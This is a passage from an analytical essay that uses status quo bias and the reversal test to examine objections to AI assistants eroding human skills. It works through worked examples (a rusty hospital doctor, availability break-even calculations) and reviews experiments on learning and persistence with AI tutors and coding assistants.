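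Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons, none of which they could test. Changing the colour costs nothing and carries no risk, most people know which colours they like, and the dealer had picked the first colour, so participants had no earlier decision of their own to defend. They conclude that the bias exists but advise caution about calling it pervasive. If knowing what one likes does weaken the bias, people who already have firm views about AI may show less of it than people who have hardly thought about the subject.

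### Causes a defender could call reasonable

People can prefer the status quo without making a mistake, because of transition costs, uncertainty about the alternatives or the effort of rethinking a decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude these explanations by making changes free and giving no extra information about the status quo. They concede that this may not have worked for the safety budget, since participants could suppose that officials had a good reason for the present division. In the replication, this scenario showed the most robust effect, and the scenario that failed to replicate gave people almost no reason to trust the existing option. The experiments may therefore have partly measured reasonable deference to an earlier decision.

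*Loss aversion* is a tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For small and moderate sums of money, Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one. Loss aversion can make a person reject both a change and its reverse. After a year of relying on AI, the programmer described earlier could fix three fewer bugs a week alone but four more with its help. If she cares equally about both abilities but counts losses double, then before the year begins she scores the change as 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses it. If she had started from the later position, she would gain three and lose four by going back, which she would score as 3 − 8 = −5, so she would refuse that too.

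The *endowment effect* is the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and cash, valued the mug at $3.12, although both groups faced the same choice. Bostrom and Ord allow that owners may simply have grown fond of their mugs, but a study of pens gives some reason to doubt this. When offered a pen or two chocolate bars, 56% of people who already had the pen preferred it, compared with 24% of the others, yet the owners did not rate pens as more attractive. They seem to have kept their pens because giving something up is unpleasant.

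If losing a skill would distress the programmer, that distress is a real harm, and she can reasonably count it when she decides for herself. It is harder to justify using loss aversion to decide what level of skill would be best for people in general, because children who are not yet born have no skills to lose. Loss aversion also can't fully explain status quo bias, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in questions that did not mention gains or losses.

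*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm. Parents who refuse a vaccine may fear its side effects more than a much more dangerous disease. Many moral philosophers think the difference between doing and allowing matters, so one can defend this tendency as reasonable in at least some cases. Omission bias also doesn't always favour the status quo. If a hospital's software will switch on an AI system next month unless someone objects, keeping the old way of working requires an action. Fear of regret is a related motive, since people tend to blame themselves more for a bad result when it follows from a change they made.

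People also tend to assume, often without thinking about it, that whatever exists is good and that whatever has existed for a long time is better. Xiao and colleagues list these assumptions among the possible causes of status quo bias, along with the liking that comes from familiarity. Age is some evidence of quality where a process of tuning has removed what works badly, so a defender of present human capacities would have to identify such a process. Nebel's argument that valuable existing things can deserve loyalty is different, because it doesn't treat their existence as evidence that they are better than the alternatives.

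### Treatment, enhancement and what is normal

Martín, Rueda and colleagues tested attitudes to changing human capacities in *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*. They wrote six pairs of stories about interventions that affect mood, the body, or abilities such as memory and attention. In one pair, a new drug improved concentration. Some participants read about a patient who took it for a sleep disorder, and others read about a healthy researcher who wanted a promotion. Participants judged, on scales from 0 to 10, whether the person had acted rightly and whether a government adviser should recommend legalising the drug.

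In the first experiment, with 347 Spanish adults, average approval was 7.8 for treatment and 5.8 for enhancement. The researchers also varied how many people could obtain the intervention, from about 15% of those interested to about 85%. They predicted that wider access would make enhancement more acceptable, but it had no detectable effect on approval. Wider access did lead participants to expect more people to use the intervention, and those who expected wider use approved of enhancement more.

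In the second experiment, 501 Spanish speakers were therefore told how many people already used the intervention. Approval of enhancement rose when use was common, while approval of treatment did not change, so the gap between them narrowed but did not close. The effect on enhancement was small, with an average correlation of 0.16. Most of the rise seemed to come before use reached about half of the population.

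This is not quite status quo bias, because a practice can be common without being the established arrangement, and in these stories the drug was still illegal in the adviser's country. Martín and colleagues also suggest two explanations that a defender could accept. Mary gains less of an unfair advantage if her rivals take the drug too, and wide use may suggest that a drug is safe, although the story had already described it as completely safe. But the finding is awkward for anyone who says that enhancement is wrong in itself, since the number of other users shouldn't affect that. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, some objections may fade as its use spreads, whether or not anyone has answered them.

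### Leaving a simulated life

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give a person any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank, believing they were real. Most people say they would refuse to enter it. *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that 84% refused in one study and 71% in another. Philosophers have taken such refusals as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself.

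The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and then to decide whether to leave it. This swaps the status quo and the change, whereas the reversal test compares a change with its opposite. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each version had only 24 participants.

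If people cared only about living in reality, about as many should have chosen it in De Brigard's study as in Nozick's original case. If they cared only about keeping the life they knew, most should have stayed in the simulation. The 54% lies between these predictions, which suggests that both motives matter, though the two stories differ in other ways. Nozick's machine promises extraordinary experiences, while De Brigard's had supplied an ordinary life. People who know nothing about their real lives might also stay because they fear those lives will be worse. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, names both risk aversion and status quo bias as possible influences.

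The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo from Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. In this version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and must now choose one for good. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 54.5% of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine, whereas only 16% of 79 people would enter Nozick's. Weijers had argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explained why people refuse the machine, but Weijers's later comparisons between intermediate versions of the story suggested that it played a smaller role. Neutralising the status quo accounted for about 12 percentage points of the roughly 40-point difference. The rest came from having people choose for a stranger and from removing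 other distractions, such as worries that the machine might break down.

Boris had also enjoyed himself far more in the machine. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then said he should choose real life. Neither life was the status quo, so status quo bias can't explain that answer. Weijers's participants may have valued reality too, but thought that enough pleasure could outweigh it. Similarly, someone might prefer to write her own code partly out of habit, but might still prefer it if she had used an AI assistant for half her career.

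### From a common bias to a particular objection

Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, argue that the public's view of cognitive enhancement is probably too negative. The paper is theoretical, applying findings from other subjects and reporting no new experiment. It lists several biases against enhancement: status quo bias, loss aversion, omission bias, risk aversion, a preference for what seems natural, and a failure to give enough weight to large numbers of people. The biases it lists in favour of enhancement are optimism about risks and the tendency of people who already use enhancers to play down evidence of harm. The paper identifies more biases against enhancement than for it, but this is weak evidence of which side has the greater effect, because one strong bias could outweigh several weak ones.

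None of these experiments included questions about AI. To test for the bias directly, researchers could tell one group that a hospital's doctors read scans alone and ask whether to bring in an AI system. They could tell another group that the system is already in use and ask whether to remove it. If each group favoured the arrangement it was told was current, the difference between the groups in support for the AI system would show how strongly the status quo had influenced them.

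Even a clear result would describe groups, not any one person in them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if 50 out of 100 people would otherwise choose an option, 59 choose it when it is labelled the status quo. If the label never puts anyone off, about 9 of those 59, or roughly one in seven, chose the option because of the label. For an option that only 10 would otherwise choose, 25 choose it with the label, 15 of them because of it. To estimate how likely it is that a given objection to AI comes from status quo bias, we would need to know how many people would object if AI were already the normal arrangement. Finding a bias also does not refute an objection, as Caviola and colleagues accept.

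## Applying the tests to AI assistants and human skills

Applying the reversal test to an objection about AI requires first choosing a parameter, and that choice largely determines the result. The complaint that AI is making people worse at their jobs is about unaided ability, while the complaint that people hand too much of their thinking to machines is about the share of mental work that machines do. The two complaints sound alike, but only the second is at much risk of failing the test.

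Bostrom and Ord applied the test to genetic enhancement, and Clarke notes that many philosophers have since appealed to it when accusing others of status quo bias. Two of the writers on AI who come closest to the same reasoning are the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in his 2025 *Atlantic* essay *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, and the blogger Andy Masley, in *The lump of cognition fallacy*. Neither mentions the test, so the applications of it to their arguments are new, as are the hospital story and the calculations further on.

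### Choosing the parameter

The programmer described earlier could fix ten bugs a week on her own before she relied on an assistant, and seven afterwards. Suppose a critic deplores this decline but would welcome a change in the other direction, such as a tutor that brings her up to thirteen. The critic objects to change in only one direction, and so does not have to explain why ten would be the best number. Appiah describes a real example, a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course. Students learned more from a custom-built AI tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, than from an active class with a skilled instructor. Someone who wants chatbots kept out of homework can welcome that result without contradiction.

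A critic can pass the test and still be wrong. The programmer's assisted performance rose by four bugs a week, which may be worth more than the three she lost unaided. An enthusiast can also be inconsistent about unaided ability. If he would praise a tutor for raising it from seven to ten but doesn't mind when an assistant lowers it from ten to seven, he needs a reason for the difference. His reason is probably that the assistant gave her something in exchange, but then he should defend the exchange and not claim that the skill was worthless. A single figure can also hide which parts of a skill have declined. The Intrinsic Perspective's *brAIn drAIn* describes a study in which pilots had kept most of their manual control but had become much worse at keeping track of where the aeroplane was.

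Some critics seem to have a proper division of labour between people and AI in mind. Eric So, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, complains in an article from the school that people are handing AI "tasks that our brains are meant to handle". If "meant" refers to evolution, the complaint covers very little office work, since human brains did not evolve to do tasks like writing quarterly reports. If it means that people are better off doing these tasks themselves, the claim needs evidence for each kind of task.

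The reversal test is more demanding here. A critic who thinks that machines should do no more of our mental work should say whether they ought to do less, and so whether it would be better if people gave up calculators, search engines and satellite navigation. She might say yes. Appiah retells Plato's story of the Egyptian king Thamus, who refused the gift of writing because he thought it would make people forgetful. A critic who shared that view would pass the test, but she would have to object to notebooks too. If she says no, she has to explain why machines were doing the right amount shortly before ChatGPT. Her best reply is probably that it matters which tasks people hand over, rather than how much work machines do.

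Hardly anyone objects to better assisted performance as such, whether that means better diagnoses or fewer bugs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, fears that when programmers merely supervise AI agents, there will be fewer and worse-paid jobs, less stable software and slower innovation, while technology companies save on wages. His prediction of less stable software is a factual claim that assisted performance will not rise. His worry about pay concerns who will benefit if it does. An article in Communications of the ACM raises the same worry about people with little training who can do skilled work with AI.

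We can reverse this objection by asking whether programming tools should be made worse so that employers would need more experts. A programmer might want that for herself, but the same policy would also have been a reason to reject compilers. Someone who objects to how the money is distributed can ask for higher wages or different taxes without wanting worse tools. The gains may also reach people whom the old arrangement kept out. Appiah describes a Boston bakery where Greek men once judged the bread by eye and nose, and burned their arms and strained their backs doing the work. After computers took over the baking, a much more varied group of men and women could do the job, though for lower pay.

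Better performance with an AI assistant may not count as an improvement in the person using it. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers the view that typing a prompt shows no particular talent or effort, so AI improves the output without improving the user. It also considers the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the head can be parts of someone's mind. Masley favours that thesis and compares a phone number stored in a phone to one stored in memory. He points out that although we can lose the phone, a surgeon could also remove part of the brain. If a doctor and an AI find a patient's cancer together, the patient has little reason to care which view is correct, but the doctor may care a good deal if she wanted to be good at finding it.

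### Calculators, navigation and essays

People who defend AI in schools often mention the calculator. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) reports that 72% of respondents to a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* opposed giving calculators to seventh graders (about age twelve). A common fear was that calculators would become a crutch. They are now ordinary in mathematics lessons, and some writers expect the same to happen with AI.

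The change of opinion is weak evidence that the teachers were wrong. Most people who judge calculators today grew up with them, so any status quo bias would favour calculators now, just as it worked against them in 1975. Kelly and Burkell give better reasons for accepting calculators. They find little evidence that calculators damaged students' arithmetic, and they think some damage would have been acceptable in exchange for more time on harder problems. They rank basic arithmetic near the bottom of a scale of abilities that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1956, which runs from simple recall up to analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

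Satellite navigation is a less reassuring precedent than the calculator, which does one routine step within a larger problem, whereas a navigation system does nearly all of the task. Kelly and Burkell cite a review that found that people who rely more on GPS know less about their surroundings and have less confidence in their sense of direction. The influence seems to run both ways, because people who navigate badly also use GPS more. Schoolchildren usually learn arithmetic before they use a calculator, but a new driver who relies on GPS may never learn to navigate without it.

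Generative AI can correct the spelling in an essay, which resembles using a calculator, or write the essay itself. Kelly and Burkell object mainly to the second use because it takes away the practice through which people learn to think critically and creatively. Evan Risko, a psychologist who studies cognitive offloading, told Time (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

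The educational psychologist Paul Kirschner draws the line elsewhere, between offloading and outsourcing. Writing intermediate results on paper is offloading, because it frees mental space for more thinking, while giving the whole problem to an AI is outsourcing, because the AI does the thinking. Kirschner counts calculators as harmless offloading because the user still decides what to calculate. But they fit that category awkwardly, since a calculator finishes the sum instead of just storing part of it, and the user of a chatbot also decides what to ask. The difference is how much the person still has to work out, which may vary from one request to the next.

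Kelly and Burkell's argument gives a critic who accepts calculators but rejects AI-written essays the kind of reason the reversal test requires. Their reason for drawing the line there would have been equally good in 1975 or 1875, because it depends on what students need to practise, not on which machines they own. It would also have been a reason against a rich student paying somebody to write her essays. But the argument doesn't support a general limit on AI. It allows AI proofreading, and Kelly and Burkell also see promise in AI that questions students and challenges their assumptions. They suggest that schools delay using AI for complex tasks until the later years.

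### Whether thinking is a fixed quantity

Masley thinks much of the hostility to chatbots rests on a mistake that Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive, named the *lump of cognition fallacy*. In economics, the lump of labour fallacy is the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that a newcomer who takes a job leaves one fewer for everyone else. The corresponding mistake about thinking is to assume that whatever a chatbot does leaves less for its user to think about. Masley replies that thinking usually creates more to think about. A person who watches a film lets other people invent the story, write the music and design the sets, but nobody calls her lazy for it, and she may think about the film for days.

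Machines can take on a larger share of a researcher's mental work even as she does more of it herself. Suppose her project involves 100 hours of mental work, and machines do the equivalent of 20. AI then makes possible a more ambitious project that involves 200 hours, of which machines do 100. The machines' share has risen from 20% to 50%, but her own work has grown from 80 hours to 100. A critic who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that she was doing less thinking.

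The argument refutes the claim that offloading must reduce thought. It doesn't show that people will use the freed time to think, and the comparison with labour gives some reason for doubt. Machines have greatly increased the amount of physical work that an economy does, but office workers do so little of the work that once kept people strong that many of them pay for a gym. Someone who uses AI to write twice as many reports might likewise be busier than ever and still lose the ability to construct an argument.

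Masley thinks it is bad to outsource thinking that builds tacit knowledge you will need later, which is why students should do their homework. It is also bad when the thinking expresses care for someone or is worth experiencing in itself, when faking it would deceive people, or when a mistake would be very serious and you do not fully trust whatever you are relying on. None of these limits depends on how much people outsource now, so Masley would easily pass the reversal test.

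Some of the people Masley criticizes would have more trouble. An article in *The Guardian* quoted a man who mocked his friend for planning to ask ChatGPT where they should meet, when a glance at a map showed a city halfway between them. Masley suggests that people who dislike such requests but have never worried about Google Maps are applying their principle selectively. His challenge is close to a reversal test, because they would have to say whether they would prefer less of the help they already accept. They could answer that a chatbot is less reliable than a map, or that the habit spreads to harder questions. If their only objection is a feeling that asking a chatbot is lazy, status quo bias is a plausible explanation.

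*Outsourcing thinking* (2026), a reply to Masley, accepts that people lose some skills they don't use, but says the more relevant question is which uses of AI are better or worse than others. Masley already concedes much of this by making an exception for tacit knowledge. It is hard to know in advance which knowledge one will need. The economic historian Johan Fourie points out that writing produces a manuscript now and also develops the judgement its author will have next year. An author who has AI first put a problem into words may get a better text but become a worse judge of it. Faster drafting can also improve her judgement by letting her test more versions of an argument, so she can't tell from the hours saved whether AI helped or harmed it.

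The Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* offers a more ambitious defence of offloading. Aristotle thought that contemplation was the highest human activity but that the demands of survival kept most people from it. The essay argues that if AI takes over the lower mental tasks, a researcher can stop hunting for sources and think about what they mean. This resembles the bargain that teachers made with calculators, and it works only if she spends the saved hours on the higher activity and the lower task was not preparing her for it. The second assumption can fail because researchers sometimes discover that their question was a bad one while hunting for sources.

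### Appiah's kinds of skill loss

Appiah thinks AI plainly causes some deskilling, and he finds it more interesting to ask what kind. Telegraph operators lost a skill when the telegraph lines disappeared, but nothing else suffered. Few people regret that they no longer scrub laundry by hand or do long division on paper. In the bakery, the loss of skill opened the work to more people. People may also exchange one skill for another. Accountants, for example, had more time for tax strategy once spreadsheets added up the columns.

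Appiah is more worried about *erosive* deskilling, in which people lose basic abilities by relying too much on a tool and gain nothing in return. *Constitutive* deskilling would be even worse. It is the loss of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy, which Appiah thinks make us human. People would have shallower conversations and pick from a menu of plausible replies instead of searching for the right word.

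These categories sort losses by the harm each one does, so they do not favour the present level of any capacity. Appiah wants to decide "without nostalgia and inertia, which skills are keepers and which are castoffs", and inertia is close to what Bostrom and Ord call status quo bias. Someone who fears constitutive deskilling would surely welcome people with more judgement and empathy than they have now. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) is more pessimistic and warns of a "hollowing-out" of faculties that people once thought they had a duty to cultivate. Its argument also passes the reversal test, because a duty to develop one's faculties doesn't end at the current average.

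The categories are less helpful when people disagree about a particular skill. Erosive deskilling is bad by definition, because Appiah reserves the term for losses without a compensating gain. People who disagree about whether programmers' loss of skill is bad will therefore also disagree about whether it is erosive. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026) similarly sorts technologies into those that displace human mental work (harmful), enhance it (beneficial) or replace it (neutral). An abacus might do any of these to mental arithmetic, and we have to know whether it was good for people before we can tell which word to use.

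Appiah's idea of *reserve skills* is more practical. These are abilities that people seldom need but must have when something goes wrong, and often only a few people need to have them. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS, although most sailors will never use a sextant at sea. This suggests another parameter for the reversal test, the number of people who keep a skill. A navy can reasonably reject both an increase and a decrease in that number, because a fleet with too few trained navigators might get lost and training too many would take time needed for other things. If the navy has compared those drawbacks, it has a good answer to the test.

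### The doctor shortage

A hospital can illustrate a version of the double reversal test. Suppose its doctors detect a certain disease in 70 of every 100 patients who have it. Then a shortage of doctors forces those who remain to hurry, and they detect only 50. The hospital introduces an AI system that raises the figure to 70 again, and almost everyone would approve. Some years later the shortage ends, and with enough doctors and the AI together the hospital could detect 90. Should it switch the AI off to return to 70?

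Most people would say no, since twenty more patients in every hundred would go undiagnosed. Bostrom and Ord's reasoning then gives a strong prima facie case that the hospital should have introduced the AI even if there had never been a shortage. This story is fairer than the original in one respect, since switching off a computer is not repulsive in the way poisoning a water supply is.

It is much less fair in another respect. The gene therapy in Bostrom and Ord's story didn't make people's brains any worse at recovering from the poison. AI may weaken the doctors who use it, so that they can no longer find 70 cases without it. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) note in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that individual doctors may lose skills or never learn them, and that the whole profession may forget how to do a task. Suppose the hospital's doctors have merely become rusty and would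 now find 60 cases alone.

| Stage | Cases found without AI | Cases found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 70 | 90 |
| During the shortage | 50 | 70 |
| After the shortage, with rusty doctors | 60 | 90 |

Before the shortage, the AI would have raised the number of cases found from 70 to 90. Afterwards it raises the number from 60 to 90, but 10 of those 30 extra cases make up for a weakness the AI itself caused. Suppose the money spent on the AI could instead pay for a screening programme that finds another 25 cases. Before the shortage, the hospital should have bought the screening programme, which would have brought the total to 95. After the shortage, it should keep the AI, because the screening programme would bring the total to only 85. The hospital is therefore right not to switch the AI off, but this doesn't show that it should have adopted the AI without a shortage.

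We can repair the test by asking whether someone would keep the AI if the hospital could switch it off and have its doctors back at 70 overnight. Someone who says yes isn't just responding to the dependence the AI created, and her answer does support adopting it in the first place. In practice the doctors would have to retrain, which is a transition cost of going back.

The double test also assumes that the people who decide whether to keep an intervention can judge it well. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes *preference inversion*, a condition in which a person wants to go on delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately alone, and discounts or denies the loss. A doctor who knows that her score has fallen from 70 to 60 and still prefers to work with the AI is delegating rationally and doesn't have this condition. A doctor who insists that she is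 as good as ever may have it, and her wish to keep the AI is poor evidence that it has been good for her. Since both doctors want to keep the AI, we could tell them apart by asking each to estimate her own score and then testing her.

People may also keep AI because they have little choice. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes employers who treat AI use as a basic expectation, and "tokenmaxxing", a practice that rewards workers for using as much AI as possible whether or not the results improve. It also describes the effects of overuse as hard to reverse. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who could work without AI, its decision to keep the system on is weak evidence of the AI's merits, because it may no longer have enough staff to switch it off.

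Bostrom and Ord's argument that transition costs occur once while benefits continue also needs care, because the people who bear the costs may not be the ones who benefit. *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026) cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey on the Industrial Revolution, which eventually made people far richer but left many English workers worse off, and those workers did not live to see the gains. Societies recovered through education after earlier technologies displaced skills. If AI also weakens learning, the recovery could take longer this time. The double reversal test can't detect this, since it covers only the situation after everyone has adjusted.

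### When AI use comes out ahead

The AI in the hospital story never failed, but real services do, so a service must work often enough to make up for the skill its users lose. Suppose a worker's accuracy is 70 out of 100 unaided and 90 with AI, and that after long use of AI her unaided accuracy falls to 60. Let *p* be the fraction of the time that AI is available. Her average accuracy as an AI user is 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*). This exceeds 70 when 30*p* is more than 10, so using AI raises her average accuracy if the service works more than a third of the time.

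A newcomer who never learned to work without AI might score only 30 unaided. Her average would then be 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which exceeds 70 when *p* is above two thirds. In general, if *U* is the original unaided accuracy, *A* the assisted accuracy and *D* the unaided accuracy of someone used to AI, the break-even value of *p* is (*U* − *D*)/(*A* − *D*).

| AI available | Experienced worker, out of practice | Newcomer who never learned | Trained worker who never uses AI |
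|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 66 | 42 | 70 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 70 |
| 90% | 87 | 84 | 70 |
| 99% | 89.7 | 89.4 | 70 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. When a service is reliable, losing unaided skill hardly affects average accuracy. At 99% availability, the experienced worker is only 0.3 points more accurate than the newcomer, which would be a small gain for years of training. A critic who bases her whole case on occasional failures must therefore show either that the service is very unreliable or that averages are the wrong measure.

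She can find such a reason in how failures are distributed. Sparrow and Hatherley warn that medicine could come to depend on a single system for a given task, because every hospital will feel obliged to use the best one, and the system with the most users collects the most data and improves fastest. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have AI 99% of the time. If their systems fail independently, about one hospital is without AI on a typical day and can send urgent patients to a neighbour. If they share one system, all hundred lose it together for three or four days a year. Average accuracy is the same, but on those days no hospital has a neighbour with working AI. The philosopher Andy Clark, who according to New Scientist regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, worries about power cuts and cyberattacks for similar reasons.

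A second AI system could serve as a backup. Sparrow and Hatherley expect this to be expensive, because hospitals must fit each system into their records and ways of working, and the money could otherwise be spent on treating patients. They also doubt that anyone can accurately estimate the risk of failure, *p* in the calculation. They add that the seriousness of a failure depends on how long it lasts, how urgent the procedure is and what alternatives remain, and that lost skills will matter less as AI becomes more reliable.

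A worker can also use AI only some of the time. Suppose that working alone one day in five is enough to keep the experienced worker's unaided accuracy at 70. On that day she scores 70, and on the other four she averages 90*p* + 70(1 − *p*), so her overall average is 70 + 16*p*. Without the practice day it is 60 + 30*p*. Practice raises her overall accuracy only if *p* is below 5/7, or about 71%. If the service is more reliable than that, practising on real patients would mean fewer correct diagnoses. Appiah suggests regular drills like those that pilots do in flight simulators, which would avoid this harm. Greengrass's scheme of asking doctors for a provisional diagnosis first would also avoid it, if it gives them enough practice.

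The calculation so far has kept the assisted score at 90 while unaided skill declined. This is its most doubtful assumption, because part of that score may come from people who notice the AI's errors. Suppose the AI alone is right 65 times in 100 and a skilled worker corrects 25 of its 35 mistakes. If her skill declines and she corrects only 15, her assisted score falls to 80, and the break-even point rises from a third to a half. A newcomer who can't correct any of the mistakes scores 65, which is lower than a trained worker's score without AI, even if the service never fails.

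How much this matters depends on what human skill adds to the task. Appiah describes research in which people and an AI together were better at telling similar birds apart than either was alone, because the people knew when to trust their own judgement. The AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people who second-guessed it made the results worse. Someone with less confidence in her own judgement might do better with the AI on a task like that. In tasks where people still catch important errors, including overseeing AI systems, average accuracy makes deskilling look better than it is.

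The calculation also values a skill only for its results, so as long as the AI is working, a doctor who could score 70 alone counts the same as one who could score 60. Sparrow and Hatherley think that exercising some skills may be part of living well, and give the example of a person whose AI does all her reasoning about her goals in life. She would not be better off for being spared the effort. Appiah describes workers at American pulp mills in the 1980s who had judged the pulp by touch and then had to watch numbers on a screen instead. The new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but one worker compared it to riding a powerful horse while somebody behind held the reins. A doctor who would rather be at 70 than at 60, even with an AI that never fails, is not miscalculating. She would presumably also rather be at 80 than at 70, so the reversal test gives no reason to suspect her of status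 quo bias.

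## Studies of whether using AI lowers unaided ability

The hospital story and the break-even calculation assumed that long use of AI lowers a person's unaided accuracy from 70 to 60. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure such falls. Some ran randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the AI caused it. But these experiments were short and tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. Other researchers followed doctors at work for months or years, during which many things besides AI can change.

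### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chat program like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had a tutor program that ran on the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Its instructions included the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes.

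With textbooks alone, pupils earned 28% of the marks on the practice problems. The plain chat raised this by 14 percentage points and the tutor by 36. In the exam, the textbook group averaged 32% and the chat group scored 5.4 points lower. The tutor group scored 0.4 points lower than the textbook group, but the margin of error runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so this can't be distinguished from no difference. The tutor probably taught pupils little more than their textbooks would have, even though it more than doubled their practice scores.

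Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse mainly because they used the chat program as a crutch and skipped the thinking that practice is for. The program's mistakes could also have done harm, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?" But its errors of reasoning, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problems. Unlike the chat program, the tutor withheld answers and had the correct ones to work from, and the experiment can't show how much each difference helped.

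All the pupils were learning, and the chat group learned less without necessarily losing any ability, so the result is evidence of never-skilling and tells us little about deskilling. The same is true of the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a 27-point quiz without AI, this half scored on average 4.15 points lower than the others, or about 15% of the marks. Anthropic, the AI company that Tamkin works for, gives the averages as 50% and 67% in its summary, a slightly wider gap.

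The assistant saved its users about two minutes on average, which could have been chance. It did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The people without it may have learned more because they made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, compared with one error for a typical user of the assistant, and the gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so extra effort doesn't seem to help unless it involves some thinking.

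Researchers are finding it harder to recruit people who will work without AI, even for money. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Experiments without such checks may underestimate AI's effect on unaided ability, because some of the scores recorded as unaided will come from people who used AI.

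### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people who have used AI also stop trying. They recruited American adults online to solve a series of fraction problems. Some participants had an assistant in a sidebar, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

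In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the assistant. This excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with than the remaining AI participants.

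The second experiment avoided this by selecting people with a short test that everyone took without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions and found larger gaps than the second. The AI group solved 76% of the questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. The evidence that brief AI use lowers unaided scores is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it makes people give up. The experiments also suggest that wrong answers from the AI were not the main problem for the Turkish pupils, because the assistant used here had the right answers and unaided scores still fell.

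Liu and colleagues offer two explanations of why people might give up sooner, neither of which they tested. The first is that when an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect the task to take less time, so working alone feels slow and tiring, and each use of AI makes the next more tempting. The second is that people who never struggle through a problem don't learn what they are capable of, so they may stop too early.

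Another possible explanation is that some of the AI group were annoyed at having just lost something useful. In the second experiment the control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen. Participants also earned nothing extra for trying harder, so a person who skipped a fraction problem in this experiment might well persist with a difficult problem at work.

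If people's sense of a normal pace does change, that matters for the double reversal test, which relies on their judgement about whether to give up something they are used to. A writer might want to keep her AI because writing without it feels unbearably slow, although it felt normal before she had it. AI would then have created the status quo she is defending. Her old sense of pace might return after a few weeks without AI, but Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether it would.

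They also asked the AI users in the second experiment what they had used the assistant for. The 61% who mainly wanted answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who wanted hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had ignored the assistant, solved 89%. They had no more help than the control group, so they were probably more able or keener from the start, in a way that three easy test problems didn't reveal. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

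The programmers' results show a similar pattern and have the same weakness. Shen and Tamkin sorted the assistant's users into six groups by how they used it. The three groups that asked for explanations averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, and the three that left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged 39% or less. But each group had only two to seven people, and they had chosen their own way of working.

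We can compare the gaps by expressing them in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. The figures for the Turkish pupils are based on the spread of scores in the textbook group.

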